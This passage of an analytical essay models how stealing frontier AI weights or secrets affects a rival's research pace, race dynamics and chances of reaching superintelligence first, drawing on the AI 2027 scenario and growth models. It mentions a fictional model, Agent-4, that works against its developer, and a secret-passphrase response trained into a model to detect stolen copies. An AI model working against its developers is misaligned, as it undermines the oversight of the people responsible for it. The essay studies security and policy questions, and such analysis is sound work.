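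If the thief would have automated its research anyway, the theft therefore has no effect on its long-run position relative to the owner. But the benefit of the theft fades slowly. If the thief had started at a quarter of the owner's software level instead of matching it, the owner would be ahead by a factor of 27 instead of 13 after four years, and by a factor of 54 instead of 34 after ten years (own calculation). So after ten years, the thief's software is still 1.6 times as good as it would have been with the worse start.

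If r is 1, the owner's software doubles every four months and the thief's every 10.5 months, so the ratio between them grows at a constant rate. If r is above 1, the ratio grows ever faster. With an r of 1.2, the equation gives infinite growth for the owner's software after about five years and for the thief's after about 13. In practice software has limits, and the thief would take 2.6 times as long as the owner to reach them.

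With an r of 1.2, the theft can therefore have a growth-rate effect even while the owner pulls away from the thief.

### If the balance of compute changes

If the thief obtains as many chips as the owner after two years, it is about 15 months behind by then. From that point it progresses as fast as the owner did at the same software level, so the delay stays constant. Over the next two years, the owner's advantage shrinks from 5.6-fold to 3-fold if r is 0.75, stays at 13-fold if r is 1, and grows from 32-fold to about 3,600-fold if r is 1.2 (own calculation). With equal compute, the thief therefore reduces the owner's proportional advantage only if r is below the feedback threshold of 1. To shorten the delay, the thief needs more compute than the owner.

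Forecasts disagree about whether China will catch up with the United States in AI. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that with weak enforcement of chip export controls, the United States will have a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks almost to nothing by 2030. With strict enforcement, it predicts a strong US lead until 2035 or later. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* is less optimistic about Chinese chips. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could be around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. These estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle.

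A state can also narrow the gap by putting its chips into a single project. AI Futures Project puts US AI compute at five times China's, but expects the leading American project to have only 1.5 to 2 times as much as a centralised Chinese one. With a λ of 0.6, centralising would raise the thief's pace from 38% of the owner's to between 66% and 78% (own calculation).

The thief also does better if the owner slows down. An owner that moves half of its compute to safety research slows by about a third, which raises the thief's relative pace from 38% to 58%. The owner would have to give up four fifths of its research compute for the thief to progress as fast. For any r, each month at full speed lets the owner stop for about 1.6 months without losing the lead, so if the owner stopped completely after a year at full speed, the thief would need another 19 or 20 months to catch up (own calculation).

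### A race to superintelligence

These results seem to give the owner plenty of time. But in a scenario from an online discussion of model theft, the owner could still feel forced to race. The owner has a model that automates 90% of AI research. At full speed, the owner needs four months to train a much better model and another four to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The thief has a fifth of the compute and needs 20 months for each step. Without the theft, the thief would have needed about 18 months to build a model as good as the stolen one.

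The theft lets the thief reach superintelligence after 40 months instead of 58. It brings both steps forward by 18 months but doesn't shorten either of them, so the thief gets a level effect, measured in time. The thief still falls further behind the owner over time. It completes the better model 16 months after the owner does and reaches superintelligence 32 months after. Without the theft, those gaps would have been 34 and 50 months.

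The thief keeps its full 18-month gain only because compute is fixed. If its compute tripled every year, then without the theft it would have about five times as many chips by the time it built its own research-automating model, and could then complete both steps much faster. It would reach superintelligence after 24 months, compared with 17 months with the theft, so the gain would shrink to seven months (own calculation).

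The scenario also assumes that a fifth of the compute makes each step take five times as long, which corresponds to a λ of 1. With a λ of 0.6, the thief would need 10.5 months for each step and 21 months in total. The owner would still finish in eight months, so its margin would fall from 32 months to 13 (own calculation).

### Why a slower thief can still cause a race

Neither side in the scenario knows how long the steps will take. The owner gives an 80% range of 2 to 8 months for each of its own steps and 5 to 80 months for each of the thief's. The thief knows more than the owner does about its own project and less about the owner's, so its ranges are 10 to 40 months for its own steps and 1 to 16 months for the owner's. So both sides think it quite possible that the thief will win.

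The thief is less likely to win than the overlap between the ranges suggests. Suppose each range describes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the delays on the two sides are independent, and a project that is slow at one step is equally slow at the other. The thief then has about a 9% chance of winning, by either side's estimates. With a λ of 0.6, the chance is about 21% (own calculations).

The thief's chance of winning would be lower if most of the uncertainty is about how hard the steps are, because an unexpectedly hard step delays both sides. To beat an owner working at full speed, the thief has to get far more research out of its chips than the owner expects, or have more chips than the owner knows about.

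Even so, a 9% chance may be enough to start a race. In the scenario, leaders on both sides fear that a rival with superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence or overthrow their political system, and they consider losing only somewhat better than extinction. They also can't check whether the other side is keeping a promise to spend half its compute on safety.

An owner that spends half of its compute on safety research takes eight months for each step instead of four. With the scenario's λ of 1, this raises the thief's chance of winning from 9% to about 22%. Without the theft, the same owner would have only about a 5% chance of losing (own calculations). So if no theft occurs, the owner can do all of that safety work and still be less likely to lose than it would be at full speed after a theft.

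The theft also leaves less time for diplomacy. In the scenario, the owner has at least 17 months to negotiate and develop ways of verifying an agreement if there is no theft, but can count on only five months after one. Although 18 months is only a level effect in a growth model, a level effect of that size can decide a race whose winner may be able to stop everyone else.

A forum post, *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, argues that preventing theft could give both sides more reason to race. If the loser can easily steal the winner's model, the winner's lead won't last long, and winning is worth less. The post presents this effect as plausible rather than likely. The effect also depends on how quickly the winner can use its lead. If superintelligence gave the winner a decisive advantage within weeks, a theft some months later wouldn't make winning any less attractive.

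### The theft in *AI 2027*

The most detailed account of such a theft is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), in which an American company, OpenBrain, competes with a Chinese one, DeepCent. By mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. Chinese intelligence believes it could steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders must decide whether to steal Agent-1 now, which would speed up their research by nearly 50%, or wait for a better model and risk being locked out.

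They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. OpenBrain keeps training Agent-2 every day, so the stolen copy starts to go out of date immediately. DeepCent also has to get it running on a mixture of chips that are harder to connect and program than OpenBrain's. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute at this point, and DeepCent should solve most of its chip problems within a month or so, with Agent-2's help.

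By August, DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain but progressing at half its pace, mainly for lack of compute. After new export controls, the gap is "more likely to lengthen than shorten". *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario by one of its authors, gives figures for how much AI speeds up each company's algorithmic progress compared with human researchers alone.

| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent | DeepCent's figure as a share of OpenBrain's |
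|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2× | 1.5× | 75% |
| April 2027 | 5× | 4× | 80% |
| August 2027 | 25× | 10× | 40% |
| December 2027 | 1,000× | 200× | 20% |

After the theft, DeepCent's speed-up gains slightly on OpenBrain's and then falls far behind. The delay, measured as the time since OpenBrain had DeepCent's current speed-up, changes much less. If the speed-ups grow smoothly between the dates in the table, DeepCent is about eight months behind in December 2026, one month behind in April 2027, and roughly two months behind in both August and December (own calculation). At the end of 2027, DeepCent still has most of the time it gained by stealing Agent-2. But OpenBrain is by then accelerating so quickly that two months make the difference between a 200-fold and a 1,000-fold speed-up.

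Sabotage explains part of this gap. Dean expects American cyberattacks to slow DeepCent's progress by 40% in December. Without them, DeepCent's speed-up would be about 333-fold, still a third of OpenBrain's (own calculation).

The simple model from the start of this section gives similar results for the first six months. With half of OpenBrain's chips and a λ of 0.6, a thief that started level in February would be two months behind in August. By December it would be 3.4 months behind (own calculation), which is somewhat further than Dean's figures put DeepCent. Compute isn't fixed in the scenario either. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) has the leading company's compute growing 3.4-fold a year. The scenario's numbers also come from its authors' judgement, so the match isn't evidence that a real theft would go this way.

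In September, OpenBrain's safety team wants to suspend the newest model, Agent-4, because it seems to be working against the company. Opponents reply that DeepCent is only two months behind and that a pause could give China the lead. A two-month lead doesn't necessarily allow a two-month pause. If OpenBrain had stopped all progress in August, DeepCent would have matched OpenBrain's speed-up after about five weeks by Dean's figures and about three months in the simple model (own calculation).

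### Stealing again and again

A thief that steals only once falls further behind every year, but regular theft can limit the delay. If the thief with a fifth of the owner's compute copies all of the owner's know-how and latest model every six months, it falls up to 3.7 months behind between thefts, and each theft brings it level again. With one theft a year, it falls up to 7.4 months behind (own calculation).

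Repeated copying therefore gives the thief the same long-run growth rate as the owner. If the thief would have grown more slowly without stealing, this is a growth-rate effect, but it lasts only as long as the thefts continue. Copying more often shortens the thief's delay and so raises its level, but doesn't make it grow faster than the owner.

The thief also depends on the owner's progress. If the owner runs out of discoveries, the thief soon has nothing left to copy. If the owner accelerates, the same delay leaves the thief proportionally further behind. A thief that is always six months behind has 58% of the owner's software level if that level triples every year, and 32% if it grows tenfold every year (own calculation).

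Copying can bring the thief level with the owner, but to get ahead, the thief has to add discoveries that the owner hasn't made. Suppose r is 1 and everything the thief discovers is new to the owner and works alongside the owner's methods. In six months, the thief's research improves its software by 49%. If it then steals everything the owner discovered in the same period, it is 49% ahead. Without another theft, the owner would overtake the thief in less than four months, but with a theft every six months, the thief's lead would keep growing (own calculation).

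This requires the thief's research to differ from the owner's, which is doubtful when both use copies of the same model. The owner would also have to learn nothing from the thief. AI Futures Project says that the United States and China steal from each other, as do OpenAI and Anthropic, and that developers also learn by using competitors' models, reading their published papers and hiring their researchers. The group thinks this is why all the big companies are within about a year of one another. It doesn't expect copying to put China in the lead. In its scenario, China steals both weights and algorithmic secrets but is "never able to fully close the gap".

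Secrets are easier to steal repeatedly than weights. Dean counts one kilobyte of the most important recent insights each month as a serious leak, and an employee can memorise that much. To steal a frontier model, a thief has to move terabytes of data. In Dean's forecast, about 2,000 people at OpenBrain have access to important secrets in 2026, and around 20 of them are passing information to China.

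Research automation makes this kind of theft harder, because the owner needs fewer people. Dean expects only 200 people at OpenBrain to have such access by August 2027, with one of them leaking, and 100 by December, with no leaks. These numbers are largely guesses, informed by historical rates of spying and by polls of small groups of security professionals. DeepCent loses its last source in August and has to train its own models from then on.

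Later models are also harder to steal. In the scenario, OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fast connections to the outside, so copying the roughly ten-terabyte Agent-3 would take more than three months. This delay depends on the model's size, so if developers come to rely on smaller models with more post-training, a thief could copy the weights faster and might be able to steal each new generation.

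## How much does the distinction matter over months rather than decades?

Economists define level effects and growth-rate effects by what happens in the long run, but an AI race could end much sooner. In the race scenario, the owner needs only eight months to reach superintelligence, so it hardly matters to the owner whether the thief's growth rate returns to normal ten years later. Ord makes a similar point about AI that speeds up research tenfold and then stops accelerating. Developers would still make a decade of ordinary progress every year, which he thinks could be dangerous even without further acceleration.

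The difference between a level effect and a growth-rate effect can show within a year, because AI software improves much faster than national economies grow. The objection would be decisive if a level effect took decades to play out, as it does in those economies.

### How long the extra growth lasts

When a theft lifts software growth above its balanced rate, the rising difficulty of discoveries gradually pulls it back down. For a small acceleration, the time in which half of the extra growth disappears is (own calculation)

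half-life = ln 2 / (β × growth rate of A) = doubling time of A / β

RAND's estimate that software roughly triples each year implies a doubling time of 0.63 years. If β is 1, the half-life is also 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. In an economy whose technology improves by 1% a year, the same β gives a half-life of 69 years.

Large accelerations fade even faster at first. If a theft makes the thief's software grow ten times as fast, growth falls to 5.5 times the old rate after a month, because by then the software has doubled and further gains are twice as hard to find (own calculation).

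The table shows a smaller acceleration, in which the theft doubles the thief's rate of progress on the first day. Each entry is the thief's lead over its no-theft path, in months of progress at the no-theft pace (own calculations).

| Months after the theft | Level effect, β = 1 | Level effect, β = 0.25 | Growth-rate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 6 |
| 12 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 12 |
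| 24 | 6.9 | 15.4 | 24 |

Over the first three months, the type of effect hardly matters, because the thief's lead depends almost entirely on the size of the initial jump. After a year, a level effect with a β of 1 has given the thief less than half the lead that a growth-rate effect would have. With a β of 0.25, the half-life is two and a half years, so the two effects stay close for longer.

Feedback also prolongs the extra growth. If AI does all the research and better software makes it proportionally more productive, β − λ replaces β in the formula. With a β of 1 and a λ of 0.75, the half-life is again two and a half years. As r approaches 1, the half-life grows without limit (own calculation). A thief just below the feedback threshold could therefore have several years of unusually fast progress and still gain only a level effect.

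### Limits to software

Growth-rate effects don't last forever either, because software can only improve so much on fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden point out that no program could make a basic calculator think like a top human expert.

They estimate the distance to the limit in two steps. A person's brain performs perhaps 10^24 calculations while learning over a lifetime. They assume that training the first AI able to automate all AI research takes about 10^28 calculations, which makes it 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the gap for language models is very roughly 100,000-fold.

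The second step, from human learning to the limit, is more speculative. Davidson and Houlden list ways in which an AI could learn more efficiently than a brain and guess at the gain from each. For example, people don't live long enough to make full use of the brain's capacity, and an AI without that limit could gain a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints another 3 to 100. Multiplying all the gains gives as much as 10^14, which they reduce to 10^10 because some may overlap.

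They expect training to become between a million and ten quadrillion (10^16) times more efficient before it reaches the limit. They acknowledge that this is far larger than any gain seen so far. The largest they cite is a 100-fold fall over three years in the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-2.

If software kept improving threefold every year, it would take 13 to 34 years to reach its limits. If a theft made the thief's software improve ten times as fast, it would take only 1.3 to 3.4 years (own calculation), so a stronger growth-rate effect has to end sooner.

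Progress could also stop well before the theoretical limit. Ord mentions a lack of suitable training data, the limits of neural networks, and weaknesses in the AI that started the process as possible causes. Two developers could therefore stop at different levels of capability, and a thief that lacks some of the owner's data might never catch up.

Ord also expects a limit on how fast progress can go. AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better initial training takes months, and a new generation of chipmaking machines takes decades. The quick improvements soon run out if nothing else changes. Suppose each round of improvement raises the software level by the same percentage, and no round can take less than some minimum time. Growth then speeds up, settles at a high constant rate, and slows as the software nears its ceiling. While the rate is constant, the thief's progress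 would look exactly like a lasting growth-rate effect.

### How much progress fits into a year?

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after a developer fully automates AI research while its compute stays fixed. They assume AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. Because experiments still need compute, this 900-fold increase in labour makes software progress only 2 to 32 times faster at first, with a median of 8. After that, the pace depends on r, which falls to zero at the limit.

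They express the results in years of AI progress at the 2020 to 2024 pace. They think compute and software each contributed about half of that progress, so a developer relying on software alone needs six years' worth of software progress to advance three years, which is roughly the distance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT.

| Progress | Chance of fitting it into one year | Into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
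| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

With every parameter at its median value, software progress is fastest after four or five months. The developer makes about four years of progress in the first year and a little more than one in the second (own calculation). Most of the acceleration ends too soon for economists to call it a growth-rate effect.

A thief with a fifth of the owner's chips would move through the same stages as the owner, at 38% of the speed. The thief would make about 1.8 years of progress in the first year and would progress fastest around the end of that year (own calculation).

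The results barely change when Davidson and Houlden allow for the time it takes to train each new model. When they also simulate the years before full automation, in which weaker AI already speeds up research, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about 30%. They assume a higher r and more room for improvement in this version because it starts from less advanced software.

They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn of "garbage in, garbage out". They are least sure how far software is from its limit. Returns might fall much sooner than they assume if later improvements need enormous experiments, or returns might stay high until software has almost reached its limit. The model leaves out pauses for safety checks, which would slow progress, and growth in compute, which would speed it up. It also can't represent a radically new approach to AI. Erdil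 and Barnett doubt that such an explosion would improve algorithms by more than a factor of ten.

### When is a lead of a few months worth having?

Banerjee's remark that stolen weights add little when open-weight models are only a couple of months behind is based on AI continuing to improve at about its recent pace. If software gets three times better every year, software with a four-month lead is about 1.4 times as good (own calculation). A buyer who can get equally good software for free in four months won't pay much for that lead.

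Soon after the release of GPT-4.5, Brundage observed in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in general-purpose language models. He argued that a company in that position can't accept security measures against theft that halve the speed of its research. If it had a four-month lead and its rival kept up its pace, it would lose the lead in eight months (own calculation).

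Brundage thinks protecting most algorithmic secrets wouldn't be worthwhile for companies, but he does want them to protect the weights of their most capable models, which few employees need to access directly. His argument depends on how much security slows research, and he expects shared investment in better tools to reduce that slowdown.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness* that even a few months' lead in superintelligence could bring a decisive military advantage. In his view, a country far behind could use stolen copies of an automated AI researcher to start its own intelligence explosion, which would erase any lead the United States had. He also thinks the model's owner needs a lead of one or two years to develop superintelligence safely, because one or two months would leave no room for caution.

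The two writers disagree less about security than they seem to. Aschenbrenner's example is a 10% slowdown, which would take 40 months to use up a four-month lead (own calculation). He also asks every US company to accept it, so that none falls behind a domestic competitor. Brundage's example is a 50% slowdown at one company acting alone.

A one-month lead matters far more during the acceleration than before or after it. In Davidson and Houlden's units, software recently doubled every three months, so a one-month lead has meant software about 1.3 times as good. At the fastest point of their median case, the same lead means a roughly tenfold difference. By the end of the second year, the difference is back to about 1.4 times (own calculation).

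Even then, Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the thief has enough compute to keep pace with the owner. Otherwise, the gap reopens soon after the theft. Aschenbrenner thinks China might build compute faster than the United States. The second is that the leader can turn better software into military power before the rival catches up. If that requires building factories or weapons, a software lead of a few months might disappear before the leader can use it.

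### What an outside observer could measure

Since all three kinds of gain can begin with the same jump, an observer has to watch what happens next.

The most direct sign of a level effect is that successive doublings of the thief's software level take longer and longer. The table compares two level effects, from a tenfold and a twofold rise in research effort, with a growth-rate effect that permanently doubles the pace. In both level-effect cases, λ and β are 1 and research effort keeps tripling every year (own calculations).

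| Doubling | Level effect, tenfold effort | Level effect, twofold effort | Growth-rate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 months | 4.4 months | 3.8 months |
| Second | 1.8 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Third | 2.9 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 7.0 | 3.8 |

The slowdown is obvious within six months after a tenfold rise, but after a twofold rise, the third doubling takes only two months longer than the first and isn't complete until month 16. Outsiders can't tell exactly which week a doubling happened, so they would need at least 16 months to notice the slowdown after a twofold rise.

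They would also have to estimate the software level from the models they can see, by comparing each model's ability with the compute used to make it. The thief has good reason to hide both the ability and the compute. The estimate also depends on which ability they measure. Ord warns that METR's time horizon could become infinite because a model stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, even if it still lacked other skills. He adds that steadily rising growth rates don't prove that an explosion is under way, since measurements over a limited period can't show what happens later.

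A second sign is whether the thief keeps progressing when it stops adding compute. Chip imports and new power plants are easier to observe than software, and export controls may create a period of flat compute in which to test this. In the earlier example where experiments are 70% of research effort and the first doubling takes four months, the slowdown would be visible after about ten months, when the second doubling ends. If AI can do the research without additional experiments and r is 0.75, the slowdown is much gentler, with the fifth doubling taking seven months and ending 27 months after compute stopped growing (own calculation). The test fails if the thief secretly moves chips from other work to research, because its research compute then rises while its total compute stays flat.

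Tadepalli's simulations show how much a good measurement of efficiency progress would help predict an explosion. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produces an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do. These figures describe his model of AI research in general, but an observer could apply the same reasoning to a particular thief.

A third sign is whether the thief's own models outperform the one it stole. This could take several months for a thief that already trains models almost as good, and years for one far behind. To tell a disguised copy from a new model, Banerjee suggests that the owner train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on the thief's product. This works only if the thief hasn't removed the response and offers public access, which a thief that wants the model for research may never do.

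Evidence of a growth-rate effect would be a series of successors that arrive faster, or improve by more each time, without a matching increase in compute. One better successor isn't enough, because the thief would eventually have surpassed the stolen model anyway. If the thief trains a new model every six months, an observer needs about 18 months to see three. Ord proposes that governments require leading developers to report how long each round of improvement takes, with separate figures for initial training and later reinforcement learning. A thief wouldn't file such reports, but the owner's figures would at least show how quickly someone with the same model could be improving it.
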